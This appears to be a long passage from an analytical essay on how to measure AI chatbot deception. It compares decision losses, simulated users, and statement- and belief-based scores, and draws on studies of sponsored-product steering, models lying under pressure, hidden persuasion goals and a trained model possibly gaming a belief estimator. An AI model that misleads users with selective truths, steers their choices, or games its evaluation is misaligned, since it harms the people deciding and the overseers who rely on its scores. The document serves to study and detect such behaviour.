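Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so it was unrelated to a book's quality. A fully informed reader's favourite among the books she saw would therefore have been a sponsored one about 20% of the time. With the promoting chatbot, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book. Assuming that each person had one clear favourite, at least 41.2% chose a different book from the one they would have chosen with full information.

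This doesn't show that the chatbot made them worse off, because they might not have picked their favourite without it either. People on the search page also hadn't read most of the books they were choosing among, so the 22.4% who picked a sponsored one could have chosen carefully or almost at random.

Suppose, as a simple model, that half of the people who used the promoting chatbot took whatever it promoted, and the other half chose as people did on the search page, where 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The share choosing a sponsored book would then be 50% + 0.5 × 22.4% = 61.2%, as in the experiment. Those who followed the promotion would get their favourite 20% of the time, by chance. If a share h of people would find their favourite without promotion, the share who would find it with promotion is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5h.

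| Find their favourite without promotion | Find it with promotion | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 45% | 32.5% | 12.5 points |
| 70% | 45% | 25 points |

If people pick their favourite from short descriptions no better than chance, the chatbot steered half of them without making their choices worse on average. If they can usually pick it, the promotion did considerable harm.

The experiment needed an extra group that chose twice. Giving the facts to a separate group wouldn't be enough, because about 20% of that group would choose a sponsored book in either case. Members of the extra group would talk to the promoting chatbot and pick a book. They would then read the opening chapter and several independent reviews of every book they had seen, and choose again from the same books before hearing anything about sponsorship. A matching group would do the same after using the neutral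 chatbot, since reading an opening chapter will change some people's minds whatever a chatbot has told them.

If 55% of the first group switched books and only 30% of the second did, promotion would have raised the departure rate by 25 points. If 80% of each group switched, the experiment would have shown steering but no sign that it made people's choices worse. Offering participants a range of cash amounts for each book, instead of a single dollar for the one they chose, would also show how much the wrong choices cost them.

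## Replacing people with simulated users

The group missing from the book experiment would have had to read an opening chapter and several reviews of every book on the list. A simulated user, a language model or formula that stands in for the person who listens and decides, can do this reading in seconds. The evaluator can also wipe its memory and have it choose again, which is impossible with a person. However, it is less clear how much its choices reveal about the choices people would make.

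### Formulas, role-play and obedience

The simplest simulated user is a formula that updates beliefs and then picks the best option, as Luca did in the house-viewing example. In the phone company example, suppose plan A costs £15 a month but may charge extra for data, in which case one customer would pay £29. Plan B costs her £22 either way. She starts out 60% sure that A charges extra, so she expects it to cost 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 29 = £23.40 and prefers B.

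The chatbot then tells her that A is great value for people who stream a lot. To update her beliefs, the formula needs to know how likely she thinks this message is in each case. Suppose she thinks a chatbot would send it 90% of the time if A had no extra charge and 30% of the time if it had one. Bayes' rule gives

P(charge | message) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1/3.

She now expects A to cost 15 + 14/3, or about £19.67, so she switches to A. If A does charge extra, her decision loss is £7 a month.

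Anyone can check this calculation, but the evaluator made up the 30%. The customer takes A if the figure is below 60%, and stays with B and loses nothing if it is above 60%. The chatbot's score therefore depends on how trusting the evaluator assumes she is.

An evaluator can instead tell a language model to play the customer, as RLHS did in training. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on chatbots tailored to individual users, GPT-4o played each human participant based on their demographics and how they described their values. In one version, it read the person's conversations with four chatbots and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. The second version is harder to get right because the simulated user also has to ask what the person would have asked.

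The third option leaves out users' judgement. The evaluator assumes that users do whatever the chatbot advises and calculates what would happen to them. By this method, the laptop shop's chatbot would cost every architecture student €400, including those who would have checked the processor first.

### One trial from start to finish

With a language model as the customer, a trial could go like this:

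1. The evaluator writes down the facts. Plan A costs £15 with 5 gigabytes of data, plus £2 for each further gigabyte. Plan B costs £22 with unlimited data. The customer uses 12 gigabytes a month and wants the lowest bill, so A would cost her 15 + 7 × 2 = £29.
2. The chatbot gets the full terms of both plans. The model playing the customer gets her needs and the two basic prices, but not A's data limit.
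3. The two models talk. The chatbot truthfully mentions that A has the lowest monthly price and doesn't bring up the limit.
4. The simulated customer picks A, for a decision loss of 29 − 22 = £7 a month.
5. The evaluator starts a fresh copy of the customer, gives it the full terms and asks it to choose. It picks B, so the choice of A counts as a departure.

The last step is an informed re-choice that avoids most of the usual problems, because the copy has no earlier choice to defend and no grudge against the chatbot. Further copies can provide the no-contact and honest-message baselines, so the same simulated customer goes through every condition. The evaluator can then directly estimate how many simulated customers the phone chatbot made worse off, whereas with people they could only set limits on that number.

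However, language models don't always give the same answer twice. If a simulated customer picks B in 90% of runs whatever it has read, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and this could be mistaken for the departure rate. The evaluator therefore has to run each condition many times and compare how often the customer picks each option.

The informed choice is also only as accurate as the description of the customer. A two-sentence description may be enough for someone who wants the lowest phone bill, but is unlikely to predict which novel a person would pick after reading ten opening chapters.

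### Households that follow every piece of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, calculated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's financial advice all their lives. They first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After excluding 48 people whose answers were too vague or looked AI-generated, they simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22. Each simulated year had four steps:

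- The program drew messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any personal figures with the simulated person's own.
- GPT-5.2 replied with up to 200 words of advice.
- A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, turned the advice into dollar amounts.
- The program drew random changes in pay, employment and investment returns, and moved on to the next year.

One simulated 26-year-old had $62,223 to allocate after tax. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund and automatic investing. GPT-5 mini turned that advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 in safe savings and $12,445 in diversified share funds.

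The advice looked good compared with what the survey respondents were doing. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, while virtually everyone in the simulation had passed that level by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, while nearly everyone in the simulation owned some.

The advice did less well against the optimal choices in a mathematical model of lifetime saving. When simulated people lost their jobs and roughly half their income, the chatbot had them cut their spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. Under the optimal choices, spending barely fell. The chatbot also kept more than 98% of retirement withdrawals at or below 4% of a person's wealth, while almost nobody making the optimal choices withdrew so little. A detailed prompt from the researchers reduced both problems. Gemini 3 Flash and the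 newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's.

The optimal model resembles a full-information baseline, but it depends on how patient and how cautious people are. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the chatbot's advice best fits someone who values next year's spending about 3% more than this year's. Most people are less patient than that, so the advice would have them save too much. One explanation they suggest is that the chatbot recommends extra saving because people tend to save less than they are told to. If so, a calculation that assumes people follow the advice exactly would count a sensible adjustment as an error. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that their results show the effect of following advice, which may differ from the effect of receiving it.

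Simulation does make it easy to change one thing and keep everything else the same. With identical random events, messages written by women led to $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than messages written by men. To find out why, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single year, the recommended share of diversified stocks was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled as written by a woman than for men's messages labelled as written by a man. The label alone accounted for about a third of this gap.

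In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane told Vereckey that the label's effect might come from bias or from reasonable inferences about men's and women's circumstances, and that a model would ideally explain such inferences to the user. The simulated households accepted everything, so they couldn't have objected to an unexplained assumption.

### Predicting who will change their mind

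A simulated user can show whether people would go along with a chatbot only if it responds to persuasion as people do. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested part of this ability with a dataset called PUPPET. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

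GPT-4o had a harmful hidden goal in two of the six groups, a beneficial hidden goal in two, and no hidden goal in the other two. It adapted its replies to the participant's background in only one group of each pair. Across all six groups, ratings moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, and a harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. A smaller study with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot found an average movement of 15.8 points.

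Four models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating.

| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Average size of error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points | +2.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points | −0.1 points |

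The correlations show that the models predicted some of the variation in how people changed their minds, but the errors are large. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o beat this by only 1.4 points, and Llama did worse. Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores didn't reliably help. The average errors in the last column look small because the median change was close to zero, which left little overall movement to predict.

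This task was also easier than simulating a user. The models could read what the person wrote during the conversation, which may have revealed a change of mind, and they didn't have to predict a decision. But all four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Tools for spotting manipulation did even worse. The researchers used GPT-4o to score the conversations on nine measures from earlier work, such as truthfulness and the use of manipulative tactics. Eight had no detectable relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

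*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. Each model played the person who had posted the opinion and judged whether a reply had changed its view. Error rates ranged from 41% for GPT-5.5, the best model, to 46%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

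Models with similar error rates erred in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% of the successful replies and 27% of the unsuccessful ones. An evaluator could therefore make the same chatbot look dangerous or harmless by choosing a different model to play the user. Some of the errors may not be due to the models, since a reply can fail because the person never read it. But the models agreed with one another much more than with people, which suggests that they also judge arguments differently from people. For example, people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

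### Simulated customers who stay interested

Sales conversations show a more specific problem. Liang Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for partners for their adult children. Payment records showed that 793 customers bought. In a sample of 374 chats, Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points and had a model write the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

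Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The customer was considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulation was much closer to the real messages for customers who eventually bought.

Telling the simulated customers that they could be bored or impatient made them all more reluctant. They now came close to the real non-buyers but seemed less interested than the real buyers. A benchmark based only on the average would have missed this, because the two errors nearly cancelled out.

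These results come from one service in one country, and a model did the classification. Among messages from non-buyers, 4.3% of both the real and the simulated ones showed someone about to buy, so the results also don't show that simulated customers buy too often. Still, a customer who stays in the conversation gives a chatbot more chances to mislead them.

Simulated users can also be too hard to mislead. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a study of simulating experiments before running them with people, mentions earlier work in which simulated participants showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning they knew more than people do. A model playing the phone customer has probably read thousands of complaints about data charges, so it may ask about them when a real customer wouldn't. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the excessive interest.

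Simulated users also tend to vary less than people, according to several comparisons reported in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026). This can distort even an average. In the formula example, a customer took plan A if she thought the chance of a chatbot praising a plan with a hidden charge was below 60%. Suppose 40% of real customers are that trusting. The average loss is then 0.4 × £7 = £2.80. If every simulated customer instead puts the chance at a middling 65%, they all choose B and the chatbot appears to cause no loss.

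A different problem arises when the same model plays both the chatbot and the customer. Suppose the chatbot miscalculates the bill for 12 gigabytes on plan A as £19. The simulated customer may make the same mistake, even when a fresh copy is given the full terms. Both copies of the customer then choose A, and the trial records no departure. Calculating the bills separately, as in step 1, catches this mistake. A bad argument that both models accept is harder to protect against. Using another developer's model as the customer should help, but perhaps not much, because the models in the Reddit study often agreed with one another.

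These faults matter more if a developer uses simulated choices to train a chatbot. Such training can work: in RLHS, real users made better purchases with the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight. But in Chen's data, 75% of simulated messages after a sales pitch showed a customer considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones, so a chatbot trained on these customers would learn to pitch too much. Even a chatbot rewarded for low decision losses might learn to put the data limit in the middle of forty contract terms, where a language model would find it but most people wouldn't.

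### Correcting the simulation with a few people

Hullman and colleagues also describe a comparison of simulated results with published ones, covering 156 studies. The models matched the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Researchers using simulated users could therefore conclude that a chatbot misleads people when its advice would hardly affect them.

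Even highly accurate predictions can bias an estimate. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, predictions that were right 90% of the time biased an estimate by roughly 30%. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than in another. For instance, if simulated customers respond realistically to an honest message but too eagerly to a sales pitch, the estimated difference between the two responses will be too large.

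*Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a statistical framework for using these models in economics, recommends collecting at least some human responses, so that simulated participants amplify the human sample instead of replacing it. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies a version of this idea, called a mixed subjects design, to large public surveys. For a chatbot, the estimate would be

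average loss = H + w × (S_all − S_matched).

H is the average loss among the people in the study, and S_all is the average loss across a much larger number of simulated users. S_matched is the average loss for simulated users with the same profiles and decisions as the people. The weight w depends on how well the simulation predicts people's losses.

Suppose 10,000 simulated customers use the phone company's chatbot and 45% choose plan A, for an average loss of 0.45 × £7 = £3.15. The evaluator picks 400 of these cases at random and gives each to a real person with a matching profile. Of these people, 30% choose A, for an average loss of £2.10. Of their 400 simulated counterparts, 44% choose A, for an average loss of £3.08. With w = 1, the estimated average loss is £2.10 + (£3.15 − £3.08) = £2.17.

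The simulated customers are much too easy to mislead, but this matters little because the same error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The 7p difference shows only that the 400 cases were slightly easier than the full set.

The gain in precision may be modest. Suppose the correlation between simulated and human losses is 0.46, the best figure in the PUPPET study. With w = 1, the estimate is less precise than the human average alone, because the simulation adds more noise than it removes. With the best weight, about 0.41, the estimate is £2.13, and the 400 people give as much precision as about 500 would without the simulation. If the correlation were 0.8, they would give as much as about 1,040. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines how best to allocate the human sample in surveys that already have a language model's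 predictions.

Researchers can also use simulation to search for rare failures. Suppose the simulated customers choose badly in 500 of 10,000 cases. Testing people on only those 500 could miss messages that fool people but not the simulated customers. If people choose badly in 50% of the 500 cases and 3% of the other 9,500, the overall rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 3% = 5.35%, and more than half of the bad choices come from the 9,500.

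With 400 people, the evaluator would get the most precise estimate of the overall rate by giving about 53 people flagged cases and 347 unflagged ones. This would be as precise as testing about 580 people on cases picked at random. The evaluator won't know the rates for flagged and unflagged cases beforehand, so they would have to run a small pilot to estimate them roughly. An even split would estimate the overall rate slightly less precisely than picking cases at random, but it would provide far more evidence about the flagged replies, which the developer needs to fix them.

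## Decision scores compared with statement and belief scores

Every decision-based score needs a decision-maker. Using people is expensive, and scores from simulated users are hard to trust. Tests of what a system says don't need a decision-maker, so an evaluator can run them on thousands of prompts in an afternoon. It therefore matters whether these tests would catch the same deceptive systems as decision-based scores.

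### Checking what the system says

The simplest statement-based score is a falsehood count, the share of a system's statements that contradict the facts. It doesn't distinguish ignorance from lying. If the phone company's database wrongly lists plan A's data as unlimited and the chatbot repeats this to a customer, the statement counts as a falsehood even though the chatbot accurately reported the database entry.

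*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares models' statements with the models' own beliefs. The evaluator first asks a model what it believes, then pressures it to say something else and checks whether the two answers contradict each other. A model that is wrong about a fact but says what it believes scores low on accuracy but high on honesty. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Leading models of the time often lied under pressure, although most scored well on truthfulness tests.

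The benchmark has over 1,500 examples in six categories, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some examples press a model to deny a well-known fact or to defend a falsehood it has already told. In others, the model's instructions contain private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story, so the evaluator doesn't have to ask what the model believes. The phone company's situation is similar, but a chatbot that knows about plan A's data charge and says only that A has the lowest monthly price would pass, because its statement doesn't contradict anything it knows.

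*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used the facts of a task to label misleading behaviour, as well as false statements, as deceptive. In one task, an adviser earns the highest commission on the product with the lowest expected return and the highest volatility, and recommending that product counts as deceptive. In another, a used-car seller counts as deceptive for concealing or playing down a known defect.

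These labels catch misleading advice that contains only true statements, and they don't require a listener. But they can also count mistakes as deception. In a third task, a guide who can see a whole maze earns money for every instruction, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide misread the maze.

### Measuring what the listener believes

In their 2025 paper on deceptive dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues compared five scores, three of which rely on another language model as a judge. The judge receives the true facts and each of the speaker's messages. It answers whether the message is intended to deceive (the deception count), rates the message from 1 to 5 (the deception rating), and answers whether the message gives "deliberately false information" (the falsehood count). Because of the word "deliberately", the falsehood count also depends partly on the judge's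 guess about the speaker's motives.

The other two scores depend on the listener's beliefs. Write φ for the list of true facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, b₀ for the listener's beliefs before the speaker's first message, and bₙ for the beliefs after the last of n messages. Then

belief misalignment = (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|) / n,

where the bars mean adding up the differences over all the facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

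In one of their examples, a house is big, is in a quiet neighbourhood and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement. The buyer starts by believing it has all five features, so two beliefs are wrong. The seller answers every question truthfully, and after three updates all five beliefs are correct. The misalignment is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67, which correctly marks the seller as honest.

The other belief measure, "deceptive regret", counts belief changes in either direction rather than lost payoffs. The buyer changed two beliefs, then three, then one, so the honest seller scores (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2, near the top of the usual range of 0 to 2.5.

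Abdulhai and colleagues calculated all five scores for conversations between pairs of language models in four tasks:

- A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate some or all of a $2 bonus.
- Two players divide up books, hats and balls, without knowing what each item is worth to the other.

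Twenty people then rated how deceptive the speakers were in 60 of these conversations, 15 from each task. The table shows how closely each score matched their ratings.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |
| "Deceptive regret" | How far beliefs move, in either direction | 0.738 |
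| Deception count | Share of messages the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages the judge calls deliberately false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating | 0.584 |

Sixty conversations are too few to separate the top two scores, belief misalignment and "deceptive regret". The margin of error runs from about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and from about 0.60 to 0.84 for "deceptive regret". Both scores come from the same conversations, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but even if their correlation were 0.9, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The lead over the deception rating is probably real.

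It's odd that a score calculated without reference to the truth does almost as well as one that measures distance from it. Perhaps most large changes of belief in these conversations were away from the truth, or perhaps raters reacted to how hard the speaker tried to persuade.

None of the five scores measures the listener's decision, so the results don't show whether a decision-based score would have matched people's ratings better. In the 2024 study that defined deception as regret, beliefs matched ratings better than payoffs did, and a mix of the two matched them best.

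### Training a model to score well

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to keep belief misalignment low in the house-viewing task. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. This 77.6% reduction is the paper's headline figure.

However, both figures were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Scores in this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5 before that. If the researchers stretched that range linearly, a score of 0.67, not 0, would mean that a listener's beliefs got neither better nor worse. The standard model's 0.49 would correspond to −0.27 on the original scale, meaning that buyers were on average better informed after talking to it, and the trained model's 0.11 would correspond to −0.84. Training clearly helped by this measure, but "77.6% less deception" is misleading if the standard model was already informing people on average.

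The average task reward also fell from 0.53 to 0.40, perhaps because an honest seller does worse when the house doesn't suit the buyer. The same score was used in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to influence the language model that estimates the listener's beliefs. A new round of human ratings would be a better test.

Another result raises doubts about the misalignment score. In the house-viewing task, five of eight models scored higher when told to be honest than when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may override an instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may add too many caveats. The models were all old, and some may have followed instructions poorly. It's also possible that the score measures something other than dishonesty.

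The paper's best-known figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns without being told to, seems to come from deception counts rather than belief misalignment. It matches the average count across the four tasks, (0.364 + 0.124 + 0.170 + 0.395)/4 = 0.263. If so, it depends on a model judge's opinion of each message, which the researchers consider a weaker measure.

### A false belief that was there all along

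One example in the paper is meant to show that belief misalignment can detect an omission. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen but never mentions that the charity has too few staff and hasn't yet helped 100 children. The deception count is zero, and belief misalignment is 0.25.

According to the recorded beliefs, the donor already thought before the first message that the charity had plenty of staff and had helped 100 children. Both beliefs were wrong at the start and at the end, so they add nothing to the score. The 0.25 comes from two new errors. The donor came to believe, falsely, that the charity had high administrative costs, which made it look worse, and stopped believing in the kitchen even though the whole conversation had been about it. The language model that estimated the donor's beliefs may have got the final ones wrong.

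Belief misalignment compares the listener's beliefs after the conversation with their beliefs before it, which are equivalent to a no-contact baseline. A speaker who notices a false belief and leaves it uncorrected therefore scores zero. An evaluator could detect this omission by comparing the listener's final beliefs with those of someone who received an honest message.

### Six conversations about a phone plan

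Take the phone customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month. Plan A has the lower basic price, but its data charges make it £7 a month more expensive for her than plan B. Here are six ways her conversation with the chatbot could go:

- **Misleading truth:** The chatbot knows about the charges but says only that A has the lowest monthly price. She concludes that A will be cheaper and takes it.
- **Ignored lie:** The chatbot says that A has no data charges, which it knows is false. She has read the terms, so she takes B.
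- **False reason:** The chatbot invents an award for plan B. She believes it and takes B, which is the right plan for her anyway.
- **Honest mistake:** The company's records wrongly list A's data as unlimited. The chatbot repeats this, and she takes A.
- **Harmful omission:** She says she likes A because its data is unlimited. The chatbot knows that it isn't, talks about something else, and lets her take A.
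- **Misread advice:** The chatbot explains the charges correctly. She thinks the monthly data allowance is weekly, and takes A.

| Case | Falsehood count | MASK-style test | Belief misalignment | Loss against full information | Was the chatbot dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading truth | Passes | Passes | Fails | £7 | Yes |
| Ignored lie | Fails | Fails | Passes | £0 | Yes |
| False reason | Fails | Fails | Fails | £0 | Yes |
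| Honest mistake | Fails | Passes | Fails | £7 | No |
| Harmful omission | Passes | Passes | Passes | £7 | Yes |
| Misread advice | Passes | Passes | Fails | £7 | No |

(The false reason raises belief misalignment only if the evaluator thought to include awards in the list of facts.)

No single score matches the last column. The MASK-style test never flags an honest chatbot as deceptive here, but it misses the misleading truth and the omission. Decision loss detects both, but it also wrongly counts the honest mistake and the misread advice as deception.

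The evaluator can avoid the false alarm over the honest mistake by counting only the facts the system had. Comparing the chatbot's message with an honest one avoids the false alarm over the misread advice, provided that customers misread both messages equally often. With these corrections, a MASK-style test and a decision-based score together would classify all six cases correctly.

Averaging over many customers also helps detect the ignored lie, because some of them will believe it and take plan A. It doesn't help detect the invented award, because that lie pushes every customer towards plan B, which causes no loss as long as B is the better plan.

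### True statements that mislead

Misleading truths, which are common in sales, are one of the kinds of rhetoric that *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for in models. The paper classes them as paltering, which covers using partial truths to obscure "essential truths". It also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech meant to influence people without regard for whether it is true, and uses a separate index to measure a model's indifference to truth.

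A judge looking for paltering has to decide which truths are essential. Decision-based scoring counts a truth as essential if knowing it would have changed the person's choice.

Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants a light laptop with a long battery life and a touchscreen. The laptop on offer has none of these. When asked about the display, the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and the shopper ends up believing that the laptop has all three. The deception count and deception rating are both zero.

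The paper gives a belief misalignment of 0.6 for this conversation, apparently because three of the shopper's five final beliefs are wrong. Its formula would give at most 3/7, or about 0.43, since the agent sent seven messages. Either way, the false beliefs show a problem that the judge missed, but not how much they harmed her. If every other laptop in her price range was just as heavy and also lacked a touchscreen, she might have bought this one even if she had known all the facts.

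### Good answers and bad decisions

Decision-based scores have a serious problem when people misread advice or never properly receive it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants named the conditions they thought were relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

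Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions.

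In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. So roughly 26 percentage points of the loss occurred before the model made a useful suggestion, and at least another 34 occurred between the suggestion and the participant's final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later.

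The models' answers were also part of the problem. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, so participants had to pick out the good suggestions themselves. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

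The decisions of people using these models departed from fully informed ones over 55% of the time, with no sign that any model was trying to mislead them. The control group, which had no contact with the models, chose about as badly, so the loss compared with no contact was close to zero. Reporting only the departure rate would make three honest but confusing models look deceptive.

Testing the models alone would have been just as misleading, because it would have overstated how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who did better than real people and only weakly predicted where real people would fail. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking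 for missing symptoms, but a high exam score wouldn't establish that.

### Changed spending without changed understanding

A conversation can also change what people do without changing their beliefs much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

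Most people asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally told them to cut back. This changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their grasp of economic concepts largely unchanged.

A belief-based score that covered only facts about inflation would have found almost nothing here. An evaluator could add a question about what people think they should do, but there is no simple fact to check the answer against. Someone who expects prices to rise might be wise to buy a car now or to save more, depending on their job, their debts and the state of their current car.

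The result also undermines the assumption in Sobel's theory of deception that people do whatever is best given their beliefs. If they did, advice that didn't change their beliefs wouldn't change their spending. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it, so an assistant can influence them just by telling them what to do.

The change in spending is evidence that households were steered, but not that they were made worse off, since cutting back may have been right for some and wrong for others.

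### What the system was trying to do

Many philosophers think that deception has to be intentional. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023) based a formal definition of deception on this view. They used structural causal games, which diagram how players' choices and other events affect one another, and derived criteria for spotting possible deception from the shape of the diagram. They were interested in systems that deceive people to achieve a goal, such as getting a good score for truthfulness.

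A decision-based score does not measure the AI's goals. The phone customer's loss is scored as £7 a month whether the chatbot hid the charges to earn a commission or left them out at random.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difference with a machine that flips two coins. One determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and won't admit it. Neither coin flip has any connection to what the user will believe or what the machine will gain, even though the announcement looks like a plan to deceive.

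Shkolnikov's test checks whether a model's falsehoods depend on what they achieve. A trader who made an illegal trade can protect the profit by denying the trade, while a trader who made none gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model prefers the false answer only in the first case, the advantage is probably part of the reason. If it prefers the false answer in both cases, it may just be bad at reporting what happened.

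Researchers could test the phone company's chatbot in a similar way. Suppose its instructions mention a commission on plan A in half of the conversations and on plan B in the other half, and everything else stays the same. If it leaves out A's data charges 70% of the time when A pays the commission and 20% of the time when B does, the commission is affecting what it tells customers. If it leaves them out 70% of the time in both cases, customers still need protection from it, but there is no evidence that the commission is the reason for the omissions.

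Greubel and colleagues did something close to this by choosing at random which investment fund their chatbot promoted, but the chatbot was following their instructions. Shkolnikov compares such a system to someone reading out a misleading script, who may well deceive the listener but didn't come up with the strategy. The investor loses the same amount either way, but the developer needs to know where the strategy came from, because deleting a line may fix bad instructions, while a habit from training could reappear under other instructions.

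Asking the chatbot why it left something out is an unreliable way to learn the reason. Shkolnikov imagines asking a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". A later answer of 7 doesn't prove that the model had already chosen 7. If its random choices are switched off until the last question, the model reaches that question in the same state in every run, yet it may give a different number each time. Its explanation for not mentioning a data charge could likewise be produced only when the user asks for one.

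Merrill and Srivastava looked for the point in a model's reasoning at which deception became likely. They kept the reasoning up to a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. In 16.0% to 58.2% of the deceptive examples, depending on the model, a single sentence raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. Altering fewer than 10% of a model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words it draws on, made such increases less likely, even in tasks the researchers hadn't used to select those heads.

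This is much better evidence of how a misleading answer comes about than a customer's phone bill. It still doesn't show that the model came up with the goal itself, because the tasks supplied the commissions and other rewards. Collecting it also requires access to the model's reasoning and internal workings, which a regulator or consumer group may not have.

### Which false beliefs count

There is a good argument for looking at decisions even when honesty is the main concern. Almost anything a chatbot says will leave somebody with a false belief. A customer who hears that plan B has unlimited data may assume this includes data abroad. A chatbot that can predict such misunderstandings would be knowingly misleading people with nearly every reply, and no amount of extra explanation would completely prevent this.

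Belief misalignment gives every fact on the list the same weight, so an evaluator who measures beliefs also needs a way to decide which errors matter. Suppose the list has five facts about plan A, and only the data charge affects the phone customer's bill. If she is wrong only about the charge, she has one false belief and loses £7 a month. If she is right about the charge but wrong about the other four facts, she has four false beliefs and loses nothing.

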